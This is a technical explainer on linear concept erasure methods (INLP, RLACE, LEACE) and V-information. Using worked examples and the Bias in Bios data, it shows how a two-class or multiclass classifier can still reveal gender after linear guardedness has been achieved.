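# Linear guardedness and what the later layers of a network can still recover

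## What linear guardedness guarantees and how it is achieved

Concept erasure means removing a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from the vectors that a neural network computes. Most linear erasure techniques aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can use the vectors to guess the attribute better than a predictor that ignores them. Fairness researchers erase gender or race in the hope that a classifier will then decide without them. Interpretability researchers erase a grammatical property and check whether a language model's word predictions get worse.

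A network turns each input into a series of vectors, one per layer. Each vector is a representation, written X, and the attribute researchers want to remove from it is the concept, written Z. To test whether X carries Z, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from X. An eraser is a function that edits X to remove Z. It usually needs examples labelled with Z for fitting, but once fitted it works on unlabelled ones. A downstream model is anything that takes the erased representation as input, whether a separate classifier or the network's own remaining layers.

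The usual test case is a collection of short web biographies, labelled with each subject's profession and gender, which Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used 393,423 of these biographies, covering 28 professions. They ran each one through BERT, a widely used language model, took the final-layer vector at a marker that BERT adds to every text, and trained a classifier to predict the profession from that vector. The classifier was right 80.9% of the time, but its accuracy depended on gender. For each profession, they subtracted the share of men it classified correctly from the share of women it classified correctly, and this gap correlated at 0.883 with the proportion of women in the profession. The classifier received only the BERT vectors, which carry information about gender along with other information from the text.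 Erasing gender from the vectors before training the classifier seems a natural remedy, but it requires a precise definition of "erasing".

### Information that a limited predictor can use

Ravfogel and colleagues first defined vectors as linearly guarded when no linear classifier can use them to predict Z more accurately than always guessing its most common value. Later definitions use a measure of information instead of accuracy.

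The classical measure is Shannon's mutual information, I(X; Z), the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents, although nobody without the key can use that information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) therefore replace this observer with a restricted one, defined by a predictive family V. This is a set of models that take X, or no input at all, and output probabilities for Z. Every family must allow its models to ignore X, which a linear model does when its weights are zero.

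Two quantities follow from the choice of V. The conditional V-entropy, Hᵥ(Z | X), is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any model in V can reach when it receives X. (Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true value.) The plain V-entropy, Hᵥ(Z), is the lowest loss for models in V that receive nothing. V-information is the difference between them:

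Iᵥ(X → Z) = Hᵥ(Z) − Hᵥ(Z | X)

Suppose Z has two equally common values. Without input, the best a model can do is assign probability ½ to each, which gives a loss of one bit per example, so Hᵥ(Z) = 1. If the best logistic regression on X also has a loss of one bit, then X has zero V-information about Z for that family, even if a larger model could predict Z from X. When V contains every possible model, V-information equals mutual information. For any V, it is never negative, and it is zero when X and Z are independent. For a restricted V, zero V-information does not imply independence.

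Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, used this measure to define erasure. An eraser h ε-guards X against Z, with respect to a family V, when Iᵥ(h(X) → Z) < ε. They mainly consider log-linear models, which apply a linear function and then convert the resulting scores into probabilities with a sigmoid or softmax. Logistic regression and the output layer of a language model are both log-linear. The paper also gives an accuracy-based version of the definition, because a tiny reduction in loss can accompany a large gain in accuracy.

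*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) extended the definition from cross-entropy to all nonnegative losses that are convex in the prediction. A loss is convex when the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss at the average of those predictions. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, but the number of wrong answers is not. Under this definition, X linearly guards Z if X is among the worst possible inputs for predicting Z with a linear predictor Ax + b, for every nonnegative convex loss.

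The worst possible inputs are exactly those on which no linear predictor beats the best constant prediction. A linear predictor can match that prediction on any input by setting A to zero, and it can do no better when the input is always the zero vector.

### Why equal group means are enough

The central theorem of Belrose and colleagues ties this definition to something that anyone can compute from a labelled dataset. For a concept with finitely many values, each of positive probability, the following conditions are equivalent:

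1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, the best constant predictor does as well as the best linear predictor.
3. Every concept group has the same mean representation.
4. The covariance between any coordinate of X and membership in any concept group is zero.
5. Every linear score has the same average in every concept group.

The step from equal means to guardedness takes a few lines. Let μ be the mean that all groups share, take any linear predictor Ax + b and any convex loss L, and look only at the examples with Z = z. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied to this group, it gives

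E[L(AX + b, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(A·E[X | Z = z] + b, z) = L(Aμ + b, z)

The equality on the right uses the assumption that the group's mean is μ. The vector Aμ + b is the same for every input and group, so it is the output of a constant predictor. Averaging the inequality over all groups shows that the linear predictor's expected loss is at least the loss of this constant predictor, and therefore at least the loss of the best constant predictor. Informally, a linear predictor cannot do better than it would if we replaced each example with the mean of its group, and when the group means are equal, the replaced examples are all identical.

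The converse can be proved with just one well-behaved loss. Suppose there are two groups, coded Z = 0 and Z = 1, and a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy loss. That constant is p, the proportion of examples with Z = 1. Because the predictor is optimal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, E[(p − Z)X], must be zero. Then p·E[X] = E[ZX] = p·E[X | Z = 1], so the group with Z = 1 has the overall mean, and the other group must have it too. Belrose and colleagues prove the general case, with any number of groups, in the same way.

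The covariance condition is equivalent to the equality of means, because the covariance of each component Xᵢ with membership in group j equals the probability of j times the difference between the group's mean and the overall mean. The last condition follows because the average of a linear score equals the score of the average input. It applies only to raw scores. A classifier that thresholds these scores can still produce yes decisions more often for one group than the other, since two sets of scores with the same average can be distributed differently around the threshold.

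He, Li and colleagues (2026) list further limits of the theorem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser, but not automatically on new data. When the means are equal, some linear scores can still be useful for ranking. A probe trained to the optimum with logistic loss on the fitting data, however, will output a constant, so it ranks examples at chance on that data by construction and is poor evidence about anything else. Equal means also do not make X and Z independent. Some newer erasers, including the one in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), aim to protect against nonlinear predictors too.

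### From repeated projection to a formula

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out*, predates the equal-means theorem. It trains a linear classifier to predict Z, then projects all representations onto the subspace where that classifier's output is zero. A new classifier can often still predict Z from another direction, so the procedure repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing the most common value of Z. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds on BERT representations of the biographies.

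Each round of INLP removes at least one dimension from the representation. When Belrose and colleagues tried to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while their own eraser removed 17. After the 20 rounds, classifiers could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

Let C be the covariance between X and Z. An affine eraser r(x) = Qx + c changes this covariance to QC, so by the theorem it achieves linear guardedness exactly when QC = 0. With two concept groups, C is a multiple of the difference between the group means, so Q only has to send that vector to zero. Many erasers do this, including the orthogonal projection that deletes the direction of the mean difference.

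LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine eraser that meets the condition while changing the representations as little as possible, as measured by the mean squared distance between r(X) and X. Let μ be the overall mean of X and Σ its covariance matrix. Let M be the inverse square root of Σ, and let P be the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of MC span. Then

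r(x) = x − M⁻¹PM(x − μ)

If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses. Reading the formula from the right:

- Subtracting μ centres the data, and multiplying by M whitens it, so that every direction has variance one and different directions are uncorrelated.
- P picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies along the direction in which the concept groups differ.
- M⁻¹ unwhitens that part, returning it to the original coordinates.
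- The eraser subtracts the result from x.

Whitening matters because the components of a representation usually correlate with each other. Deleting a direction removes the concept and everything else that varied along it, even though the remaining directions could have supplied some of that other variation. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that projecting out the mean difference is the same operation as LEACE when the data already has zero mean and identity covariance. On ordinary data the two operations differ, and LEACE makes the smaller edit.

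Belrose and colleagues show by how much with an example in their appendix. Let X₁ and Z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. This gives four equally likely points (X₁, X₂). Before erasure, a linear predictor can recover Z perfectly, since X₂ − X₁ = Z. The mean is (0, 1) when Z = +1, (0, −1) when Z = −1, and (0, 0) overall.

Here X₁ has variance 1, X₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The whitening matrix that results sends a point (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + 2x₂)/√5. The covariance with Z is C = (0, 1), which whitens to (−1, 2)/√5, or about (−0.45, 0.89), a vector of length one. Now follow the point (1, 2), for which Z = +1. Whitening takes it to (1, 3)/√5, about (0.45, 1.34). Its component along (−0.45, 0.89) has size exactly 1, so the projection returns (−0.45, 0.89) itself. Unwhitening turns this into (0, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) from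 (1, 2) leaves (1, 1). The same steps for the other points, next to the result of an orthogonal projection that deletes the second coordinate, give:

| Z | Original point | After LEACE | After deleting X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Both erasers give the two groups the same mean, (0, 0). LEACE moves every point by 1, for a mean squared change of 1. Deleting X₂ moves two points by 2 and leaves the other two in place, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE makes the smaller change because X₁ contains information about X₂ and none about Z, so the eraser can rebuild part of X₂ from X₁ after removing the concept.

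Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and RLACE on BERT representations of the biographies. RLACE finds its projection by training it against a linear classifier. Only LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance accuracy at predicting gender while making only a small edit, though RLACE came close. LEACE removed a single dimension and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

### Four points with equal means

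In the worked example, the erased groups happened to end up identical, so no predictor could separate them. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell give an example with four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, where some predictor still can. The smallest version of their example replaces each cluster with a single point.

Suppose X takes the values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with equal probability. Let Z = 1 when the two signs agree and Z = 0 when they differ. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), and so do (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so by the theorem X already linearly guards Z. Every linear score has the same average in both groups. For example, 3x₁ + x₂ + 2 takes the values 6 and −2 where the signs agree, and 4 and 0 where they differ, so it averages 2 in both groups. The best logistic regression assigns probability ½ to every point, and its loss is a full bit.

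LEACE therefore leaves X unchanged, because the covariance C is zero, which makes P the zero matrix and reduces the formula to r(x) = x. Multiplying the two coordinates still recovers the concept exactly, since the product is +1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = 0. The mutual information between X and Z is one bit, the most that a two-valued concept allows, while the V-information for log-linear models is zero.

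### Whether later computation can bring the concept back

A downstream model performs further computation on the erased representation, and information theory has a general theorem about further computation. The data-processing inequality states that for any function t,

I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

No processing of X can add information about Z. If a model q predicts Z well from a transformation t(X), then the model that computes t(X) and applies q predicts Z equally well from X. Over all possible models, the best prediction from X is therefore at least as good as the best prediction from t(X). For the same reason, if an eraser made X fully independent of Z, no later layer or classifier could recover any information about Z.

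A restricted family need not contain the composite, and then the argument fails. In the four-point example, let t(x) = x₁x₂. For log-linear models, Iᵥ(X → Z) = 0. But a logistic regression given only x₁x₂ can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing its weight, so Iᵥ(t(X) → Z) is one bit.

Xu and colleagues regard this as a strength of V-information and illustrate it with encryption. A text and its RSA-encrypted form have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation can convert one into the other. But decryption makes the label easier to predict for a person or a language-processing model with ordinary resources. Xu and colleagues say V-information violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more mildly that nothing is violated, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.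 Both descriptions are correct, since the first concerns what a limited predictor can do and the second concerns Shannon information. Networks routinely do this kind of processing, as their layers learn features from which a simple final layer can predict well.

The composition argument also shows which computations preserve guardedness. If t is a linear map, a log-linear model applied to t(X) is also a log-linear model of X, so V-information cannot rise. For any other downstream computation, the guarantee depends on whether that computation followed by a linear predictor is still equivalent to a linear predictor. Belrose and colleagues include a similar condition when they motivate erasure. They argue that if no classifier in V can predict Z, the network cannot use Z either, provided that V is expressive enough relative to the network.

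Earlier work had assumed that linear guardedness was enough if the remaining layer was linear. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed splitting a classification network into an encoder and a final linear layer, and erasing the concept Z between the two. They wrote that the final layer "will have no knowledge of Z" and concluded that retraining it on guarded vectors would ensure fair classification. They did not extend this claim to nonlinear models. In a separate experiment on word embeddings (one vector per word), their erasure method, INLP, cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They said this was expected because INLP targets only linear information.

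*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) relies on the same assumption. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove a linguistic property from BERT's representations and measured the change in word-prediction accuracy. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%, so they concluded that BERT uses part of speech to predict words. Erasing the markers of where a phrase begins raised accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%, so they concluded that BERT does not use these markers at that point in the network. The second conclusion holds only if later layers cannot recover the erased property. Elazar and colleagues assumed this when they wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, "the information cannot be used by the model". They were more careful in their discussion,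 where they warned that INLP removes only linear information and reported that probes on later layers sometimes did better than probes on the edited vectors themselves.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell found that the assumption fails just after the linear layer. The layer's raw scores are a linear function of the guarded representation, so a log-linear model can't recover any information about Z from them. But a classifier outputs the label with the highest score, and picking the highest score is not a linear operation.

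## A two-class linear classifier on gender-erased biographies

When a classifier has only two labels, picking the highest score means comparing one number with a threshold. A model that sorts biographies into nurses and physicians computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, adds a constant, and answers "nurse" if the result is positive. One flat boundary separates the two answers, and it is a line if the vectors have two dimensions. Someone who sees only the answers learns only which side of the boundary each biography lies on. This is the most favourable case for linear erasure. Under assumptions stronger than equal group means, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved one result about how much the answers can reveal about gender and another about how differently the classifier can treat women and men.

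### Two linear classifiers in a row

Suppose a company erases gender from its vectors, trains a two-class linear classifier on them and publishes each prediction Ŷ, coded as 0 or 1. An observer then trains a second model to guess gender, Z, from Ŷ.

To limit what the observer can learn, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell use δ-discretized log-linear models. Such a model is a logistic regression whose probability is rounded to either δ or 1 − δ, where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a label's probability becomes 0.9 if the logistic regression puts it above ½, and 0.1 if it puts it below. The observer can therefore tell which label is likelier, but not by how much.

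The key lemma states that two of these classifiers in a row are equivalent to one. The company's classifier outputs 0 on one side of its boundary and 1 on the other (the lemma assumes that no point lies on the boundary). The observer's model receives only this output, so it can produce at most two probabilities, one per side. If both round to the same value, the observer makes the same prediction for everyone, as a model with zero weights would. If they round to different values, the prediction changes exactly at the company's boundary, so a single discretized model with the same boundary can make the same predictions directly from the vectors.

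Theorem 3.2 of the paper follows at once. Let h(X) be the erased representation and let I_δ be V-information for the discretized family. Then

I_δ(h(X) → Z) < ε implies I_δ(Ŷ → Z) < ε

The reasoning is the same as for the data-processing inequality, and it works here because the lemma keeps the combined model inside the family.

The lemma needs the rounding. Without it, the observer's model could output 0.7 on one side of the boundary and 0.2 on the other. A single logistic regression cannot generally imitate such a jump, because its probability changes gradually across the space. The four-point example shows that the theorem fails for ordinary log-linear models. Take the classifier that answers 1 when x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive:

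| Point | Z | Score x₁ + x₂ + 1 | Answer Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The line separates the point (−1, −1) from the other points. When the classifier's answer Ŷ is 0, Z is always 1, and when Ŷ is 1, Z is 1 with probability one third. A logistic regression on Ŷ can reproduce these probabilities, which lowers its loss from 1 bit to about 0.69 bits. For log-linear models, the vectors had zero V-information about Z, but the answers have 0.31 bits. A two-class linear classifier can therefore leak a concept that is fully erased by LEACE's criterion.

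### Equal means do not limit accuracy

Theorem 3.2 survives this example because its premise fails there. A discretized model with δ above ½ has a loss of −log₂ δ when its preferred label is right and −log₂(1 − δ) when it is wrong. Its average loss thus depends only on how often it is right, and the V-information works out as

I_δ(X → Z) = (A − A₀) · log₂(δ / (1 − δ))

Here A is the accuracy of the best linear decision rule and A₀ is the share of the most common value of Z. The rule "guess Z = 1 if the answer is 0, and Z = 0 if it is 1" is right on three of the four points. No line does better, since none separates the two groups completely. With A = 0.75, A₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the vectors and the answers each have about 0.79 bits of discretized V-information, so the vectors were not guarded against this family to begin with.

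The theorem's premise is therefore a condition on accuracy. Equal means do not guarantee that condition, because they place almost no limit on accuracy. For example, a representation might have a single coordinate and cover two groups of 100 people. In group A, 99 people have the value 1 and one has −99. In group B, 99 people have the value −1 and one has 99. Both groups have mean 0, so linear guardedness holds and LEACE changes nothing. But the rule "guess A if the value is positive" is right for 198 of the 200 people.

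Logistic regression cannot use this, because any weight that makes it slightly confident at 1 makes it far more confident at 99, where the person belongs to the other group. The loss on those two people cancels the gain on the rest. Accuracy counts a confident mistake the same as any other, so the theorem about convex losses does not cover it.

Under the accuracy-based definition of guardedness, a representation is ε-guarded if no linear decision rule predicts Z with accuracy ε or more above the majority guess. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell motivate this definition with a model that gives the correct label a probability just above ½ on every example, so its accuracy is perfect but its loss is close to that of a constant guess. This argument is weaker when the family includes all log-linear models, because multiplying the model's weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero.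 The four-point example avoids this problem because even the best log-linear model there has the loss of a constant guess.

### From accuracy to equal treatment

The second result concerns demographic parity, the requirement that a classifier gives each answer at the same rate in every group. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell measure departures from it with an L1 gap, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference between the two groups' rates. With two answers, this gap is twice the difference between the positive rates. If a classifier answers "nurse" for 30% of women and 20% of men, the L1 gap is 0.2.

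If the two values of Z are equally common and the representation is ε-guarded in terms of accuracy, any two-class linear classifier on that representation has an L1 gap of at most 4ε (Proposition 4.4).

The proof turns the classifier into a predictor of Z. Let a be the positive rate in the group with Z = 1 and b the positive rate in the group with Z = 0, and suppose a is larger. Guess Z = 1 for every positive answer and Z = 0 for every negative one. The guess is right for a share a of one group and a share 1 − b of the other. Each group is half of the data, so the accuracy is

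½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

The classifier's answer is a linear decision rule on the erased vectors, so this guess is too. Its advantage over the 50% majority guess must therefore be less than ε, which makes a − b less than 2ε and the L1 gap less than 4ε. If b is larger than a, reversing the guess gives the same limit.

The four-point classifier reaches the limit. It outputs 1 for half of the group with Z = 1 and all of the group with Z = 0. The L1 gap is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, four times the best linear advantage of 0.25, so the factor of 4 in the limit cannot be reduced.

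*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) has an earlier lemma that also derives demographic parity for data with equal numbers of each value of Z. The lemma makes the much stronger assumption that both values of Z are equally likely given the classifier's internal representation, which rules out nonlinear prediction of Z as well. Proposition 4.4 assumes only that linear decision rules fail to predict Z.

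One of the conditions that *LEACE* proves equivalent to equal means is that every linear score has the same average in all groups. Belrose and colleagues call this "statistical parity", but score parity is a better name because "statistical parity" usually means demographic parity in the fairness literature. The two conditions differ in the table above, where the average score is 1 in both groups but the positive rates are 50% and 100%.

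Researchers often substitute score parity for demographic parity because thresholds are hard to optimise. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026), for instance, penalises differences between the groups' average scores during training, but warns that a smaller penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that under many such relaxations, a model can satisfy the constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair".

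Proposition 4.4 requires balance between women and men overall, but not within each profession, so it applies even if nearly all the nurses are women. When it applies with a small ε, it also limits how accurate the profession classifier can be. According to an inequality cited in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), if a two-class classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. Suppose 60% of the women in a dataset and 10% of the men are nurses. If a classifier answers "nurse" equally often for both, its error rates for women and men must add up to at least 50 percentage points.

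A perfect nurse classifier on these people would have positive rates of 60% and 10%. If there were equal numbers of women and men, guessing gender from its answers would be right 75% of the time. Conversely, then, an erased representation that still supports such a classifier cannot be guarded in terms of accuracy with ε below 0.25.

### Groups of unequal size

The factor ½ in the proof comes from the equal group sizes. When one group is much larger, always guessing that group is so accurate that a classifier can treat the groups very differently without its output making a more accurate guess possible.

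Suppose a classifier gives a positive answer for 90 of 900 men (10%) and 60 of 100 women (60%). An observer who guesses "woman" for every positive answer and "man" for every negative one is right about 60 women and 810 men, or 87% of the total. Always guessing "man" is right for 90%. The classifier's answers do not help the observer beat the majority guess, even though the L1 gap is 1.0, as large as in the four-point example.

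To check that this breaks the proposition, let the representation be a single coordinate that equals 1 for people with a positive answer and 0 for everyone else. Only four linear decision rules are possible: always "man", always "woman", the observer's rule and its reverse. Their accuracies are 90%, 10%, 87% and 13%, so the representation is ε-guarded in terms of accuracy for every positive ε. Requiring equal means would have ruled it out, since the group averages are 0.1 and 0.6. Neither condition implies the other, because the four points have equal means but a large accuracy advantage, while this example has unequal means and no accuracy advantage.

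The proposition holds if we measure accuracy by the balanced error rate, the unweighted average of the error rates in the two groups. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) uses this rate to measure how well one can predict a protected attribute. Here the observer is wrong about 10% of the men and 40% of the women, so the balanced error rate is 25%, compared with 50% for any constant guess. Weighting the groups equally restores the factor ½ in the proof. If no linear rule has a balanced error rate below ½ − ε, the L1 gap is at most 4ε, however unequal the groups are in size.

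AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, also detects the difference that plain accuracy missed. He et al. show that a two-valued label, used as a score for Z, has an AUROC of ½ plus half the difference between its rates in the two groups. In this example, the AUROC is 0.75.

### The test on biographies

The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of automated recruiting. The researchers searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dated from 2014 to 2018, for English lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 biographies. The most common occupation was professor (118,400 biographies) and the least common was rapper (1,406). Most biographies of this kind use the third person, so the pronouns indicate a gender,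 probably the one the subject identifies with. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary gender label does not fit everyone.

The task is to predict the occupation given in a biography's first sentence from the rest of the text. In one invented example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse, and the remaining sentences mention a degree from Lehigh University and experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his" reduced the gender differences in the classifier's results but did not remove them, because other words act as proxies for gender. Editing the vectors is one way to deal with those proxies, and the dataset has remained a standard test for erasers, including the one in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025).

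Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested their results on the biographies used in *Null It Out*, with 255,710 for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing. They again started from BERT's final-layer vectors and reduced them to 256 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then erased gender with RLACE.

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) designed RLACE as a game between a logistic regression and a projection. The algorithm alternates between training the regression to predict gender from the projected vectors and changing the projection to raise the regression's loss. The projection may delete only a fixed number of dimensions. Because the set of such projections is not convex, the algorithm searches a larger convex set that also contains averages of projections. In their test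 on BERT vectors of the biographies, deleting a single dimension lowered the accuracy of linear gender prediction from 99.32% to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% achieved by always guessing the more common gender.

In the later experiment, newly trained log-linear models predicted gender from the erased vectors less than 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. If the genders were balanced and no linear rule could do better than that, Proposition 4.4 would limit the difference between the two positive rates to 4 points. With a 53.52% majority, the limit is much looser. If a classifier answers "yes" for 16.9% of the more common gender and for nobody of the other, an observer can use its answers to guess gender correctly 55.5% of the time. That is only 2 points above the majority guess, but the positive rates differ by almost 17 points. The gender split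 can be more uneven within a pair of professions such as physician and nurse than in the whole dataset, which loosens the limit further.

The 2-point figure also comes from models trained with cross-entropy, whereas Proposition 4.4 requires the best accuracy of any linear classifier. On the four points, the best logistic regression does no better than chance, although a line can classify 75% of them correctly. A probe trained with cross-entropy can therefore miss the leakage that the accuracy condition is meant to exclude.

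For the downstream task, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell drew 15 random pairs of professions, among them physician and nurse, professor and dentist, and photographer and surgeon. They compared three estimates of V-information about gender:

- The original vectors, before erasure, show how much a log-linear model could learn about gender in the first place.
- An ordinary classifier predicts one profession or the other from the erased vectors. A second log-linear model then predicts gender from its answers alone.
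- An adversarial classifier has the same form, but they trained it together with the second model to make gender as predictable as possible. Its two answers no longer correspond to professions.

The adversarial pair of models forms a neural network with one hidden unit. Because a hard threshold has no useful gradient, the network was trained with a smooth logistic function instead. The threshold was restored for testing, which did not raise the loss. Theorem 3.2 covers only discretized models, whereas RLACE guards against ordinary ones, so the rounding was applied after training and the measurement was repeated for a range of values of δ.

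The original vectors contained a lot of information about gender at some values of δ. The adversarial classifiers' answers contained less, but more than zero, and the ordinary profession classifiers' answers contained significantly less than the adversarial ones. The paper presents these results as curves averaged over the pairs and does not report parity gaps.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell attribute the adversarial leakage to RLACE not generalising perfectly to held-out data. This is compatible with Theorem 3.2, under which the answers leak no more than the vectors do, because the vectors were only approximately guarded. Ordinary classifiers leak little because training them to tell dentists from professors does not particularly favour a boundary that picks up the remaining gender information. Their results therefore describe typical use and do not set an upper limit on leakage.

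The adversarial result is closer to a worst case and addresses the weakness of the 2-point probe. A hidden unit with a steep logistic function can act like the line that cuts off (−1, −1), so the network can find leakage that a single logistic regression cannot. Gradient training might still miss the most revealing boundary, so the measured leakage is a lower estimate of what a two-class classifier could reveal. That estimate was modest for two labels, but when Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell gave the adversarial classifier four or eight labels, it recovered almost all the information about gender.

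## A multiclass softmax classifier on the same biographies

The full biography task has 28 professions, and a classifier for it computes one linear score for each. It then picks the profession with the highest score. With more than two labels, this step can reveal far more about gender than a single threshold can.

### From scores to a label

A multiclass log-linear model has a weight vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ for each of its K classes. Its raw score, or logit, for class i is wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model predicts the class with the highest logit.

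If X linearly guards Z, a logistic regression on all K logits predicts Z no better than a constant guess, because the logits are linear functions of x.

A softmax classifier scores class i above class j where (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + bᵢ − bⱼ is positive, which is one side of a flat boundary. With two classes, this is the only boundary. With K classes, the predicted class must score above the other K − 1, so each class occupies the overlap of K − 1 half-spaces, a convex region with flat sides. Someone who sees the predicted class knows which region x lies in and can guess the gender separately for each region. They can guess "woman" in two regions at opposite ends of the space and "man" in the regions between them, which no single linear rule on x can do.

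A logistic regression that predicts Z from the label has a separate weight for each label, so it can learn the share of women under every label. The label's V-information about Z therefore equals the mutual information between them. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot exceed I(X; Z), but equal group means do not give a tighter upper bound.

### Four points and four classes

The four-point example shows the full effect. Take four classes with the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), where α is any positive number, and set the constants to zero. For α = 1 the logits are:

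| Point | Z | Class A (1, 1) | Class B (−1, 1) | Class C (−1, −1) | Class D (1, −1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | A |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | C |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | D |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | B |

Every logit averages zero both over the points with Z = 1 and over those with Z = 0. But the label is A or C exactly when Z = 1, so it determines Z.

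At (1, 1) the probability of class A is e²ᵅ / (e²ᵅ + 2 + e⁻²ᵅ), which is about 0.78 for α = 1 and 0.995 for α = 3. Larger weights make the classifier more confident without changing its label, so the leak does not depend on confidence. For α = 1, classes A and C together get probability 0.79 where Z = 1 and 0.21 where Z = 0, so a linear rule on the probabilities also recovers Z perfectly.

Three classes are enough to recover Z from the predicted class. Let the three logits be x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and the constant 1. The classifier then predicts the first class at (1, 1), the second at (−1, −1), and the third at the two points where Z = 0. Guessing Z from the predicted class is therefore right 100% of the time, compared with 75% for the best two-class classifier on these points.

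### The general theorem, with repairs

Theorem 3.4 of Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell generalises the example. It assumes a K-Voronoi distribution, in which K flat boundaries through the origin divide the space into regions and all inputs in the same region have the same value of Z. Regions with the same value need not touch. The theorem states that even if X is ε-guarded against log-linear models, some multiclass log-linear model predicts labels with V-information about Z arbitrarily close to one bit.

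The proof builds that model. Write the boundaries as θₖ·x = 0 for k = 1 to K, and give each region that contains data its own class. For region j, let sⱼ(k) be +1 if the region lies on the positive side of boundary k and −1 otherwise. The weight vector of class j is

wⱼ = α Σₖ sⱼ(k) θₖ

Take any x in region j. All the signs match, so its score for class j is α Σₖ |θₖ·x|. Its score for another class m is the same sum with a minus sign in front of each term where the two regions' signs differ. Hence

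wⱼ·x − wₘ·x = 2α Σ |θₖ·x|, summed over the boundaries that separate the two regions

Two different regions have at least one boundary between them, and the proof assumes that no input lies exactly on a boundary, so the difference is positive and class j has the higher probability. The ratio of the two classes' softmax probabilities is e raised to this difference, and it grows without limit as α increases. The printed proof gives the limit as 1, but it should be infinity, since a limit of 1 would make the two classes equally likely. Finally, a second log-linear model with a large positive weight for each label where Z = 1, and a large negative weight for the others, predicts Z with a loss as close to zero as desired.

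The printed theorem is also stated for a model with K classes, one per boundary, but the construction uses one class per occupied region. The four-point example has two boundaries, the coordinate axes, and four occupied regions. A two-class model cannot recover Z there, because no line separates the two groups. One class per occupied region is always enough, and sometimes fewer are, as in the three-class model.

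Another gap is that the theorem places its assumption on the original vectors X, whereas the classifier receives the erased vectors h(X). In the worked example for *LEACE*, the boundary x₂ = x₁ separates the two groups perfectly before erasure, so the original data satisfy the assumption. After erasure, both groups are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. The theorem therefore needs to assume that each region of the *erased* space holds one value of Z. The one-bit figure also assumes that the two values are equally common. Otherwise the limit is the entropy of Z, which is below one bit.

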